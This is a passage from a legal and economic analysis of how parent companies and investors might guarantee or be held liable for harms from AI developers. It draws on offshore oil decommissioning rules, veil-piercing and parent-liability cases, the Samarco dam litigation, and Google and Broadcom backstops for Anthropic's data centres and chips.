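In Fieldwood, the money came from former owners and sureties, so the case did not test a parent guarantee. It did show that having several liable companies can protect the taxpayer even while they fight one another. A platform can often stand for a few more years while companies litigate, but someone injured in an AI accident may need the money at once. The dispute is a strong argument for the seven-day payment and the confession of judgment in the federal guarantee terms.

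### Britain, Norway and Australia

The British government can make a parent company responsible for decommissioning without asking it for a guarantee. Under section 29 of the Petroleum Act 1998, the government serves a notice requiring the recipients to prepare a decommissioning programme. Section 30 lists who may receive a notice, including the operator, the licensees, the owners, and any company associated with them. Two companies are associated if one controls the other or a third controls both. Control generally means holding half or more of the shares or votes, or being entitled to half or more of the profits or assets.

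Once the government approves the programme, section 36 makes each company that submitted it responsible for carrying it out. A parent that received a notice may therefore have to pay for the whole programme, even though it never held the licence. Under section 31, however, the government cannot serve a notice on a company that is merely associated, such as a parent, while it is satisfied that the other companies have made adequate arrangements, including financial ones. A parent can protect itself by making sure its subsidiary has enough money, which gives it a reason to act long before the field closes.

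Section 10-7 of Norway's Petroleum Act lets the ministry require security when it grants a licence or at any later time. If a licensee belongs to a group, the ministry normally asks the parent for a guarantee at the start. The security can cover both the licensee's obligations and its possible liability for its petroleum activities, including pollution damage, for which licensees are liable without fault under section 7-3. Norway therefore obtains parent guarantees for possible accidents as well as for the eventual removal of platforms. Under section 5-3, a company that sells its share of a licence also remains secondarily liable for decommissioning costs.

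Australia widened its rules after the owner of the *Northern Endeavour*, a floating production vessel in the Timor Sea, became insolvent. Woodside, a large oil company, had sold the vessel to a small company called Northern Oil and Gas Australia. In 2019 the safety regulator halted production because of corrosion. The owner went into administration that September and liquidation the following February, and the government took over the vessel. Woodside had left the field, and the law gave the government no practical way to make it pay. Parliament instead made the whole offshore industry pay a levy of 48 Australian cents per barrel of oil equivalent, much as Friedman would make other AI developers pay for one developer's disaster.

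Parliament also changed the Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage Act. Since March 2022, the regulator or the minister has been able to order former titleholders (holders of the right to produce) and related companies to clean up. They can also order a company to clean up if it has gained significant financial benefit from the operations or has been in a position to influence how the titleholder meets its obligations. The government describes these powers as a last resort. The test of benefit or influence is much broader than the British test of control and could cover an investor with a small stake.

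### What carries over to AI

Engineers can estimate the cost of decommissioning from experience. By 2024 American regulators had collected actual costs for about 2,050 wells, 1,235 platforms and other facilities, and 1,020 pipelines. Even with these records, switching from P70 to P50 estimates would alone reduce the required security by $2.1 billion. Without such records for AI, a regulator could not calculate the P70 cost of releasing a new model. It would have to base the size of a guarantee on something else, such as what a backer can pay or how much the backer must stand to lose before it would press for precautions. A fixed cap, which the American oil rules allow, would suit this situation well.

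An oil company begins to owe decommissioning when it drills a well, so a guarantor that leaves the next year remains liable for decommissioning it, but an AI developer owes accident victims nothing until someone suffers harm. If an AI guarantee copied the American exit terms, a backer that grew worried about a new model could give notice and owe nothing for an accident six months after it left. To prevent this, the guarantee could cover any harm from a model released while the guarantee was in force, whenever the harm occurred. A backer would want an end date for that coverage, because developers cannot recall a model whose weights they have published.

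Offshore oil rules for uncertain harms, such as spills, secure far less money than a disaster can cost. American regulations require offshore operators to prove that they could pay between $35 million and $150 million for an oil spill. The Deepwater Horizon spill cost BP more than $60 billion. Victims could collect because BP was rich and chose to cover the liabilities of the subsidiary that held the lease. In the settlement that became final in 2016, BP's American holding company and its London parent guaranteed the subsidiary's payments of about $20 billion over many years. The two companies had reason to agree because the sum was known by then and the alternative was more litigation. A backer asked to sign a guarantee before an AI accident would have neither reason.

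Oil regulators can also insist on a guarantee because a company needs their permission. Norway can refuse a licence, and the American bureau can refuse to approve the transfer of a lease until the buyer has provided security. No American law requires a licence to train a frontier model. A statute could still require large developers to have a guarantee, but if the only sanction were a $1 million penalty like California's, a developer might pay it instead. An order stopping the release of a model without a guarantee would come much closer to the oil regulators' power. Unlike an oil company, whose field cannot be moved, a developer could still train elsewhere.

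Requiring control limits which companies could be asked for a guarantee. The British test would easily cover Alphabet as the parent of Google DeepMind, but Microsoft owns 24 per cent of OpenAI and Amazon owns 14.7 per cent of Anthropic, both well short of half. The Australian test might cover both investors, because they profit from the developers' growth and sell them computing power. It is harder to say whether it should, since Amazon would be liable for releases on which it has no vote. The British test would avoid this problem but leave OpenAI and Anthropic without a guarantor.

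The liability of former owners has a closer counterpart in AI. A group that feared a lawsuit could sell a dangerous model, or the subsidiary that ran it, to a company with few assets. If the seller remained liable for harm from models it had trained, as Large remains liable for its ten wells, it would still have a reason to be careful. Only the buyer would be liable for capabilities it added, though a court might find it hard to tell which capability had caused the harm, since capabilities are harder to tell apart than wells.

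A credit test would be a poor way to decide who needs a guarantor. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+. If the company itself had that rating, it would fail the American test of 2024 and pass the one proposed in 2026, but neither result would show whether it could pay for an AI disaster. Ratings measure the chance that a company will repay its ordinary debts, and they cannot account for a kind of accident that has never happened. A disaster might also damage the developer and the guarantor's AI business together, just as the fall in coal prices weakened the big mining companies together. A regulator could set a minimum credit rating for guarantors, but it should also limit how much each one may guarantee in total, as the American bureau did before 2024.

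The AI duty most similar to decommissioning would be closing a failed developer safely. Somebody would have to guard or destroy the model weights, preserve the safety records, and watch for misuse of models that customers were still running. An engineer could estimate the cost, which would be mainly for security staff and computing for a year or two. A cloud company such as Amazon or Google could do much of the work. Its lack of votes in the developer would matter less once the developer had stopped operating and a court or regulator had authorised the work. Developers do not generally owe this duty today, so a law or contract would have to create it. A backer could then guarantee it on nearly the same terms as a parent guarantees the removal of a platform, by promising to do the work or pay for it within seven days.

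## When courts make a parent or investor pay without a guarantee

Offshore oil laws specify which parent companies and former owners must pay when a field's owner cannot. No similar law specifies which backers of an AI developer must pay. If a developer ran out of money and nobody had guaranteed its debts, its victims would have to persuade a court that a shareholder should pay.

Claimants without a guarantee could ask the court to pierce the corporate veil, which means disregarding limited liability and making the shareholder pay the company's debt. They could also sue the shareholder for its own conduct, which is known as direct parent liability. This claim leaves limited liability intact because the shareholder pays for its own wrong.

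In the storage company example, a solvent leak left the neighbours $38 million short. If the shipping group that owned the company had emptied the company's bank account whenever a creditor appeared, a court might pierce the veil and order the group to pay the shortfall. If one of the group's own engineers had told the company to keep using a cracked tank, the neighbours could sue the group for negligence, even if the group had kept its finances completely separate from the company's.

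### Veil piercing in the United States

The test for making a shareholder pay a company's debts varies by state but usually has two parts. The shareholder must have dominated the company so thoroughly that it had no real existence of its own, and respecting limited liability must lead to fraud or a similar injustice. Owning all the shares does not satisfy the test, and in most states an unpaid debt alone is not a sufficient injustice.

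The best-known example is *Walkovszky v Carlton*, a taxi case in which Fuld (1966) wrote the majority opinion for New York's highest court. John Walkovszky was badly hurt when a taxi ran him down. The company that owned it had two taxis and carried the legal minimum of $10,000 of insurance on each. According to his complaint, William Carlton was a shareholder in ten such companies, which shared financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garages. Walkovszky argued that Carlton had split up the fleet to defraud the public and should pay personally.

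The court dismissed that complaint. It reasoned that a driver with one cab could lawfully form a company and buy the minimum insurance, so Carlton did not commit fraud by doing so ten times. If the minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it. Carlton would be personally liable only if he had been running the business as his own, for example by moving money in and out of the companies as it suited him. Judge Keating dissented. He thought Carlton had deliberately underfunded the companies and drained their income to avoid paying for accidents that were bound to happen. Walkovszky rewrote his complaint, and the new version survived Carlton's motion to dismiss (*Walkovszky v. Carlton*, New York Appellate Division, 1968).

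Fuld treated Carlton's liability separately from the wider taxi business's. He accepted that a court may hold a whole enterprise responsible when its companies are only fragments of it. In an earlier case, a company that had put its name on the cabs and had serviced, inspected and dispatched them had to pay for an accident in a cab that a related company owned. Victims could use the same reasoning against a technology group that places a dangerous model in a small subsidiary. If Google's staff had trained the model on Google's machines and sold it under Google's name, the subsidiary would look much like the company that owned the cab.

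California's courts may be more generous to victims. Keating relied on *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961), in which the California Supreme Court held an organiser of a swimming-pool company personally liable for a child's drowning because he had taken part in running the company and it had never had any substantial assets. But OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and courts often apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated. Delaware's courts look for an abuse of the corporate form, so victims would need to show more than the injustice of going unpaid.

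### The narrower English rule

English courts are even more reluctant. Cape Industries was an English company whose group mined asbestos and sold it in America through subsidiaries. People made ill by the asbestos at a Texas factory won a judgment against Cape in a Texas court, then tried to enforce it in England. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), the Court of Appeal refused to enforce it. The court held that Cape itself had not been present in the United States, and that a group may use separate companies so that future liabilities fall on one of them rather than another.

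The Supreme Court restated the rule in *Prest v Petrodel Resources* (2013), a divorce case about London houses owned by the husband's companies. Lord Sumption said that a court may pierce the veil when someone deliberately evades an existing legal obligation, or frustrates its enforcement, by putting a company he controls in the way. The husband had placed the houses in the companies long before the marriage broke down, so he had not used them to evade his obligations to his wife. She obtained the houses anyway, because the court found that the companies held them on trust for him.

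Under this rule, the timing of a reorganisation matters greatly. A group that moved its riskiest AI work into a poorly funded subsidiary today would not be evading any existing debt, even if it clearly did so to avoid future liability. If the group moved the subsidiary's money out after an accident, a court could recover it in several ways, including under insolvency law, and might not need to pierce the veil.

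### How often courts pierce the veil

Robert Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, examined about 1,600 reported American cases and found that courts had made shareholders liable for their company's debts in roughly 40 per cent of them. The rate was about 37 per cent when the shareholder was another company and 43 per cent when it was a person. Claims over injuries and other wrongs succeeded less often than claims over contracts. No court in these cases made the shareholders of a publicly traded company pay its debts.

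Later counts produced different rates. Peter Oh (2010), in *Veil-Piercing*, collected 2,908 cases and found that courts pierced the veil in almost 49 per cent of them, and that injury claims succeeded no less often than others. John Matheson (2009), in *The Modern Law of Corporate Groups*, studied only cases involving parents and subsidiaries. In several hundred decisions from about two decades, he found that courts had pierced the veil about one time in five. Matheson's figure is the most relevant to a company such as Alphabet.

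These rates don't measure the chance that a parent will have to pay after its subsidiary fails. Suppose 1,000 companies collapse and leave victims unpaid, and lawyers think only 100 of the cases are worth bringing against the shareholders. If 60 of those settle and courts pierce the veil in 16 of the other 40, researchers reading the judgments would report a success rate of 40 per cent, though courts pierced the veil in only 1.6 per cent of the collapses. Settlements also hide some payments by shareholders, so the published rate could be too high or too low.

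Thompson's finding about public companies suggests that Anthropic's shareholders are very safe from such claims now that its stock trades on an exchange, but it is weaker evidence for a strategic investor such as Amazon, because most holders of listed shares are small investors whom nobody would bother to sue. The finding also applies only to the shareholders of a listed company, so it would not help Alphabet resist a claim over one of its subsidiaries.

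### Liability for the parent's own conduct

The US Supreme Court explained how to keep the two kinds of claim apart in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998, reproduced by FindLaw). CPC, later renamed Bestfoods, had owned a chemical manufacturer whose Michigan plant polluted the surrounding soil and water. Federal law made anyone who "operated" a polluting plant liable for the clean-up. The trial court held CPC liable because CPC owned the whole subsidiary, chose its directors and put its own officials in senior posts there.

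The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. Control of a subsidiary matters to veil piercing, but direct liability depends on whether the parent ran the plant, and in particular whether it managed the waste or made the decisions about complying with environmental rules. When people who hold posts in both companies do the subsidiary's work, a court will presume that they are acting for the subsidiary. A parent may monitor the subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies without becoming liable.

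CPC might still have been liable because of what one employee, G.R.D. Williams, did. The trial court had found that he took control of various environmental matters at the subsidiary and told it how to answer regulators. He had no post there, so he may have been acting only for CPC. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower court to examine what he had done.

*Bestfoods* interprets a pollution statute, so it does not settle when an AI backer would be negligent, but courts could make a similar distinction. If an Alphabet executive sat on a subsidiary's board and voted to release a model, a court would presume that she was acting for the subsidiary. An Alphabet safety manager who had no job at the subsidiary but ordered its engineers to skip a test would be in Williams's position.

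In England the usual claim is that the parent owed the victims a duty of care. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued Vedanta, a London-based mining group, over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. The Supreme Court said that a parent's duty depends on how far it took over, controlled, supervised or advised on the operation that caused the harm. A parent may also be liable for flawed safety rules it imposes on the whole group, or for telling the public that it supervises its subsidiaries when it does not. Vedanta had described its role in the group's environmental standards in published material, and the court thought this was enough to let the case proceed.

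*Okpabi v Royal Dutch Shell* (2021) concerned oil spills in the Niger Delta. The Supreme Court again allowed claims to proceed, and said judges should apply ordinary negligence principles, not a special test for parent companies. It also criticised the lower courts for deciding disputed facts before the claimants had seen Shell's internal documents.

Neither ruling found a parent liable. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting fault, and the Shell claimants were still preparing for a full trial in 2025. But if an AI developer's parent promised on its website that it oversaw the safety of every model in the group, victims could cite the rulings and that promise to argue that the parent had taken responsibility for protecting them.

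### The Samarco dam

BHP's liability for the collapse of a Brazilian dam is the closest precedent for a strategic investor. The Brazilian mining company Vale and a subsidiary of the Australian group BHP each owned half of Samarco, an iron-ore producer. On 5 November 2015, Samarco's Fundão dam collapsed and released more than 40 million cubic metres of mining waste. The waste killed 19 people and travelled over 600 kilometres down the Doce river to the Atlantic. More than 600,000 Brazilian people, businesses and public bodies sued BHP in London, where it was listed on the stock market at the time.

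The English High Court found BHP liable for a dam collapse in Brazil on 14 November 2025. It applied Brazilian law, under which anyone "directly or indirectly responsible" for a polluting activity must pay for the damage, even if they were not at fault. According to Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse*, Brazilian courts consider whether a company controlled, took part in, financed or profited from the activity, or created the risk.

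BHP argued that it had only used the ordinary powers of a shareholder, while Samarco's own large teams planned and ran the projects. It also argued that funding a company and taking its dividends could not by themselves create liability. But the judge could rely on more than money, because BHP's representatives sat on Samarco's committees and BHP's iron-ore team in Brazil was involved in everything from dividends to detailed operations. BHP had also reviewed, approved and funded the raising of the dam, which contributed to the collapse.

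The judge found that BHP had been negligent too. It knew, or should have known, about the dam's poor drainage. Part of the slope had failed in August 2014, and even BHP's expert agreed that this should have prompted a study of the dam's stability. The judge concluded that a study would have revealed the danger by September 2014, more than a year before the collapse. She rejected a third claim, based on controlling shareholders' duties under Brazilian company law, because only the company can enforce those duties. The court held BHP liable for its own part in the disaster and did not pierce Samarco's corporate veil.

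BHP has failed to overturn the decision. The High Court refused permission to appeal in January 2026, and the Court of Appeal also refused it on 6 May. Fraser (2026), in *Municipio de Mariana & Ors v BHP Group (UK) Ltd & Anor*, found "ample evidence" for the trial judge's conclusions. In November the Court of Appeal agreed to hear a different appeal, about whether a committee of claimants may replace their law firm, according to Parreiras (2026), in *Justiça britânica autoriza recurso sobre troca de advogados de atingidos*.

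The victims are still far from being paid in England. Malay Mail's *UK court blocks BHP appeal over 2015 Brazil dam collapse liability* (2026) gives April 2027 as the expected start of the damages trial, while Fraser puts the trial in the second part of 2027 and into 2028. BHP expects any further damages trials to finish only after 2030, according to TNOnline's *Corte londrina rejeita pedido da BHP para recorrer de decisão*. It also expects about 40 per cent of the individual claimants to drop out because they have already accepted compensation in Brazil. By the time of the appeal, the two sides had spent more than £300 million on the case. With a guarantee that covered final judgments, the two sides would still have argued over Samarco's own liability, but the victims would not have had to prove what BHP's managers knew and did.

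Ben Wolfe, a lawyer quoted in New Law Journal's *BHP held liable for Fundão dam disaster* (2025), called the ruling a reminder that English courts can hold investors as well as parents liable for disasters abroad. But the court was applying a strict Brazilian statute, and Macfarlanes' *BHP liable in landmark £36bn claim over Mariana dam mining disaster* leaves open whether a case under English law would end the same way. For AI investors, the ruling shows that holding less than a majority does not protect a company that helps run the business. But BHP had much more power over Samarco than Amazon has over Anthropic.

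### Promises made after a disaster

A year before the English judgment, Vale and BHP's subsidiary BHP Brasil had agreed to something very like a guarantee. In October 2024 they and Samarco settled the Brazilian authorities' claims for R$170 billion, about $31.7 billion (BHP 2024). R$38 billion of this had already been spent on compensation and repairs. Samarco must pay another R$100 billion over twenty years and carry out work worth roughly R$32 billion, such as resettling communities. If Samarco cannot fund or perform an obligation, BHP Brasil and Vale must each take on half of it. Brazil's Supreme Court ratified the agreement on 6 November 2024, according to NS Energy.

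The two shareholders are formally the secondary payers but will probably supply most of the money in the early years. Samarco's court-approved reorganisation plan caps its contribution at $1 billion from 2024 to 2030, though the shareholders may also direct some of Samarco's spare cash to the victims. The instalments alone total about R$38.6 billion ($7 billion) by the end of BHP's 2030 financial year.

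The promise also has limits that people drafting an AI guarantee could easily copy by accident. Each shareholder is liable only for its own half, so if Vale failed, BHP Brasil would not have to cover Vale's share. The promise came from BHP Brasil, not the group's Australian parent, so if BHP Brasil could not pay, the Brazilian authorities would again have to get past its owner's limited liability.

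BP made similar promises after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. Two months later, under intense pressure from the White House, the group agreed to pay $20 billion into a trust for victims over several years and pledged American assets as security. In 2014 a federal judge found BP's subsidiary grossly negligent, which exposed it to much larger fines. BP's American holding company and London parent guaranteed the subsidiary's settlement payments only after that ruling.

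In both disasters, a guarantee allowed the liable company to pay over time. A government that accepts instalments over fifteen or twenty years needs to know that someone will still be able to pay the later ones.

An AI developer's backer might agree to similar terms after an accident if it risked being sued itself or had a valuable stake to protect. Amazon, for example, could have good reason to keep Anthropic in business because of its stake in the company. But Amazon would have little reason to agree if the accident had made that stake worthless and Amazon had played no part in the accident.

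### Lawsuits that name AI backers

Victims have begun to sue companies that support AI developers, and their main claims concern the backers' own conduct. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the developer and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, who killed himself in 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on the developer's Character.AI service. The developer's founders had left Google to start the company, and they returned in 2024 under a deal that licensed the developer's technology to Google.

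Google said that the two companies were entirely separate. Garcia claimed that the technology Google had supplied for the chatbot was a component of a defective product, and that Google had knowingly helped the company cause harm. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed both claims to proceed. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

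In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut after long conversations with ChatGPT. Their estates filed separate suits against OpenAI and Microsoft that December, hers first, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his paranoid delusions. Adams's estate also alleges that Microsoft approved the model's 2024 release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short.

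If that is true, Microsoft did more than invest. The estate would still have to prove that Microsoft had a real say in the release and used it carelessly, and that proper tests would have prevented the deaths. In August 2026 Axios counted a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or other harms.

Elon Musk's claim against Microsoft in *Musk v. OpenAI* concerns an alleged breach of charitable purpose rather than an accident. Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI as a charity, accused it of abandoning that purpose and Microsoft of aiding the breach. He wanted the companies to give up their gains, which his expert put at between $13 billion and $25 billion for Microsoft. In January 2026 the judge ruled that a jury should hear the claim against Microsoft. To succeed on such a claim, a plaintiff must show that the backer knew of the developer's wrongdoing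 and gave it substantial help. Investing in a company that later causes harm would not normally meet that test.

### The three main relationships

Alphabet controls Google DeepMind completely, so it meets the first half of the American test for veil piercing more easily than any outside investor. Victims would also have to show that Alphabet had misused the corporate form, which would be very hard if the debt were owed by Google, which has enormous assets. They would have a better case if the debt were owed by a subsidiary that Alphabet had left with no money while Google ran its business. A direct claim against Google would be simpler if Google had helped to train or sell the model, because it would be liable for its own work. Alphabet would be at risk mainly if its own staff had made the safety decisions, or perhaps, under English law, if it had publicly claimed to supervise those decisions.

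Microsoft faces little risk of veil piercing over OpenAI, because it owns 24 per cent of a company that has its own board and staff and has raised enormous sums from other investors. Direct liability is a more realistic risk, because Microsoft may build OpenAI's models into its own products and resell them through its cloud, as BCLP's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026) describes. Microsoft would be the seller if one of those products injured someone. Someone suing Microsoft over an injury caused by ChatGPT would need evidence that Microsoft had taken part in the decision that led to it, as the mother's estate alleges.

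Amazon is further from both kinds of liability. It has no votes at Anthropic, whose shares now trade publicly, so a court would have no obvious reason to treat the two companies as one. According to BCLP, Amazon distributes Anthropic's models through its cloud service but doesn't have the kind of rights over Anthropic's technology that Microsoft has over OpenAI's. Amazon could still be liable for its own service, for example if it disabled a safeguard or ignored reports that a customer was using a model to attack hospitals. Anat Lior, the Drexel law professor, told Axios that companies that host and deploy models may deserve some of the liability when their choices contribute to harm.

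BCLP also observes that a cloud company whose chips shape a developer's models becomes part of the product. BCLP's point is about commercial power, but a victim's lawyer could try to use it to support a component claim like the one Garcia made against Google. The supplier of a sound component is not usually liable for a dangerous product unless it played a substantial part in integrating the component into the product. Amazon's engineers may help Anthropic run its models efficiently on Amazon's chips, but that would not show that they helped decide whether a model was safe.

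European law may soon give victims another party to sue. The EU's new product-liability rules, which apply from December 2026, cover software and do not require proof of fault. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim against the importer, and a company that sells a product under its own name counts as a manufacturer. A backer that sells a developer's model under its own brand would therefore be easier to sue than one that only holds shares.

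### Whether liability keeps backers out of safety decisions

A common objection to direct parent liability is that it discourages backers from getting involved in a developer's safety work. Microsoft's engineers might notice a flaw that OpenAI had missed, but if reviewing a model could make Microsoft liable for it, the company's lawyers might prefer that the engineers not review it. The developer would then lose a useful check, and victims could sue only the developer.

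American law leaves more room for involvement than this objection allows. Under the approach in *Bestfoods*, Amazon could read Anthropic's test results, press for a larger security budget and insist on outside audits without being treated as running Anthropic's operations. It would risk liability if its own employees started deciding which tests Anthropic runs. But the court judged a parent's conduct by accepted norms of corporate oversight, and there are no settled norms for a cloud company overseeing a frontier developer, so a cautious lawyer would advise Amazon to involve itself much less than the law may allow.

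Staying out also gives less protection from liability than it seems to, at least outside the United States. BHP was liable partly because it failed to act on warnings, and Brazilian courts treat financing and profit, as well as control, as grounds for liability. In England, a parent that publicly claims to oversee its subsidiary but doesn't may be more exposed than one that made no such claim. A silent investor without votes would still be hard to sue under English or American law, so the objection is strongest for a company in Amazon's position.

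*Bestfoods* made it legally safer for parents to get involved in pollution control, but Akey and Appel found that emissions rose after the ruling. This does not support the idea that liability drives controlling parents away from safety, which implies that parents should have done more about pollution once getting involved was safer. An outside investor may behave differently because, unlike a controlling parent, it can withdraw from safety decisions.

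Congress has already dealt with this problem for banks. In *US v. Fleet Factors* (1990), a federal appeals court suggested that a lender could be liable for a borrower's pollution merely because it could influence how the borrower handled its waste. Banks complained that they could no longer supervise their borrowers safely. In 1996 Congress provided that the ability to influence a borrower does not make a lender liable, and that a lender may monitor the borrower, enforce the loan's terms and require the borrower to clean up. A lender that takes over decisions about environmental compliance loses this protection. A similar rule for AI could list the audits and inspections a backer may carry out, and leave the backer liable for the decisions it makes itself.

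Even without such a rule, defenders of direct liability can reply that a backer that takes part carefully should have little to fear, because negligence law imposes liability only for carelessness. If Microsoft's reviewers had found a dangerous flaw, reported it in writing and recommended a delay, their report would be strong evidence in Microsoft's defence.

The reply is weaker if courts make mistakes. Suppose that Amazon could review Anthropic's releases and cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. If a disaster would wipe out its $290 billion stake, the review would save Amazon an expected $290 million a year. But suppose that, after a disaster, there was a one-in-five chance that a court would wrongly blame the reviewers and order Amazon to pay $100 billion. The expected cost of that mistake would be $180 million a year, so the review would still be worthwhile.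 If the court might order $200 billion, the expected cost would rise to $360 million and Amazon would do better not to review the releases. Strict liability would make matters worse, because even a court that made no mistakes could hold a careful reviewer liable.

A guarantee would change this calculation. If Amazon had already promised to pay $100 billion of the victims' damages after a disaster, it would owe that money whether or not it had reviewed the model. A review would save it another $100 million a year in expected payments on the guarantee. A mistaken finding of negligence would add nothing to its bill for the first $100 billion, provided the contract counted guarantee payments towards any damages Amazon owed for its own conduct. Amazon would still have reason to fear getting involved if the damages could exceed the guarantee. A legislature could remove most of that fear by protecting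 guarantors that carried out the agreed inspections properly, while leaving them liable for recklessness.

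## The guarantees backers already give for data centres and chips

Google and the chip company Broadcom have promised landlords and lenders tens of billions of dollars in case Anthropic, or a company that rents buildings for it, stops paying. The finance industry calls such a promise a backstop because the guarantor covers a shortfall after a default. No backer has publicly guaranteed the damages a developer might owe for an accident, but the terms of these backstops show what a wealthy company wants before it will guarantee the obligations of a developer it does not control.

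### Chips for Anthropic

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom. Lenders led by funds managed by the investment firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal. The company buys racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, to limit how much they lend before the racks are there to secure the debt.

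The debt has three layers, called tranches, and Broadcom supports two of them.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease and pay the rent itself, presumably while another customer uses the chips. Alternatively, it can arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom pays whatever those lenders are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The B lenders are paid last and have no claim on Broadcom.

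Suppose Anthropic defaulted with $28 billion of A1 and A2 debt outstanding, along with all of the B debt. If the racks sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $13 billion and the B lenders would get nothing from the sale. If the racks sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would recover $2 billion. The $29 billion limit would matter only if the chips became almost worthless while nearly all the debt was outstanding.

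As Epoch AI describes the deal, Broadcom must pay if Anthropic stops paying, whatever the reason. If a model caused a disaster, a regulator halted it and Anthropic ran out of money, Broadcom would owe the lenders up to $29 billion. An outside company has therefore already accepted part of the financial risk of an AI disaster, but only for the lenders' benefit. People injured by the model would have no claim on Broadcom, and might have to compete with it in Anthropic's bankruptcy, because Broadcom would normally become a creditor once it had paid the lenders.

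### Rent for data centres

Most of the published guarantees for data centre buildings involve Fluidstack, which rents data centres from their owners and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. At five sites, the project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion for construction and expect to repay it from Fluidstack's rent. Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

The terms vary from site to site. At Lake Mariner, where the debt is $3.2 billion, TeraWulf has to finish the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building when it receives it, under a ten-year lease, and Google's support for a lease begins only when the lease does. If Fluidstack later defaults, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a termination payment that goes towards the project's debt. Google does not guarantee Anthropic's payments, so it would owe nothing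 if Anthropic stopped paying but Fluidstack found another customer and kept up the rent.

In return for its guarantees, Google obtained rights to buy shares in some of the site owners. According to Barchart's *Google Piles On Off-Balance-Sheet Risk to Fuel Its AI Chip Push*, the shares could amount to roughly 14 per cent of TeraWulf and 5.4 per cent of Cipher, which owns another of the five sites. Bloomberg's *Google Backs Crypto Miner Deal In Rush for AI Data Centers* (2025) reported that Google would guarantee $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's $3 billion, ten-year agreement with Cipher.

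In July 2026 Google went further and agreed to guarantee Anthropic's own obligations at a project in Texas. The guarantee covers four of Anthropic's data-centre leases and its contracts to buy power from a 1.6-gigawatt gas plant on the site, according to Quartz, which drew on reports by CNBC and Reuters. Google promised only the minimum that the lenders needed to complete the financing, which began with a $14 billion bridge loan (a short-term loan that the borrower plans to replace). In exchange, Google was likely to receive about 20 per cent of the data-centre and power project.

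The Texas deal is the closest known precedent for a strategic investor guaranteeing a frontier developer's safety obligations. Google has no votes at Anthropic, so a backer's lack of control does not by itself rule out a guarantee. But Google needs little control to protect itself against unpaid rent, because it can see at once when a tenant misses a payment and its other agreements let it take over the lease. These protections would not help it much if it guaranteed a developer's safety obligations and the developer's model was dangerous.

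The original lenders may not remain the beneficiaries for long. In August, the Financial Times' *Banks to offload $15bn of debt for Anthropic data centre* (2026) reported a planned bond sale for a Google-backed site, probably the same one. Investors who had never dealt with Google would then rely on its guarantee. The bond market usually handles this with a trustee, who enforces the guarantee for whoever holds the bonds at the time. A safety guarantee could use a trustee because it too would have to protect people who have never dealt with the guarantor.

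Guaranteeing rent may also make a backer less willing to accept a long safety pause. If Anthropic stopped selling a model for a year and missed its rent in Texas as a result, Google would have to pay it. This is unlikely given Anthropic's present cash, but it could easily happen to a smaller developer whose backer had guaranteed its leases.

### What the promise is worth

The interest rates on the chip debt give a rough measure of what Broadcom's promise is worth. The A2 lenders accepted 5.75 per cent, and the B lenders required 8.5 per cent. On $24 billion, the difference comes to $660 million a year.

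Epoch AI treats the rate difference as an upper bound on what Broadcom's support saves, because the B lenders both lack that support and are repaid only after the A1 and A2 lenders. Suppose lenders would have asked 7 per cent for the A2 debt if it had ranked ahead of B but had no support from Broadcom. Broadcom's promise would then save 1.25 points, or $300 million a year, and the better ranking would account for the other $360 million.

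The saving also shrinks as Anthropic repays the debt. If the A2 balance fell evenly from $24 billion to zero over five years, it would average $12 billion, and the promise could save at most about $1.65 billion in total.

This bound holds only if lenders would have supplied the whole sum without Broadcom's backing. They lent $4.5 billion without it, but might have refused to lend another $24 billion or demanded more than 8.5 per cent for it. Anthropic announced the building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, and arranged much of the financing before its revenue jumped. If lenders would have refused the full amount, the main benefit of Broadcom's promise was that Anthropic could get the chips at all.

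A safety guarantee has no comparable market price. Lenders can estimate the chance that Anthropic will miss its rent and the resale value of a rack of chips, and they lose money if they are wrong. The 1 per cent risk of a $500 billion accident in the earlier example was an assumption. A guarantor setting a fee for such a risk would have no second tranche to compare it with.

### What the guarantors disclose

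Alphabet publishes the total of its guarantees every quarter. At the end of June 2026, it could have owed at most $43.8 billion under its data-centre backstops (Alphabet, 2026). It recorded a liability of $815 million for them, which reflects the chance of default. The agreements run for up to 15 years, and the maximum Alphabet could owe falls as the tenants pay. If a tenant defaults, Alphabet can use the building or sublet it. In some circumstances it can also end its obligation with a termination payment, and shares or cash from the other parties may cover part of the cost.

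The totals have risen quickly.

| Date | Maximum under data-centre backstops | Maximum under energy guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $16.9 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $43.8 billion | $7.6 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $48.0 billion | $16.2 billion |

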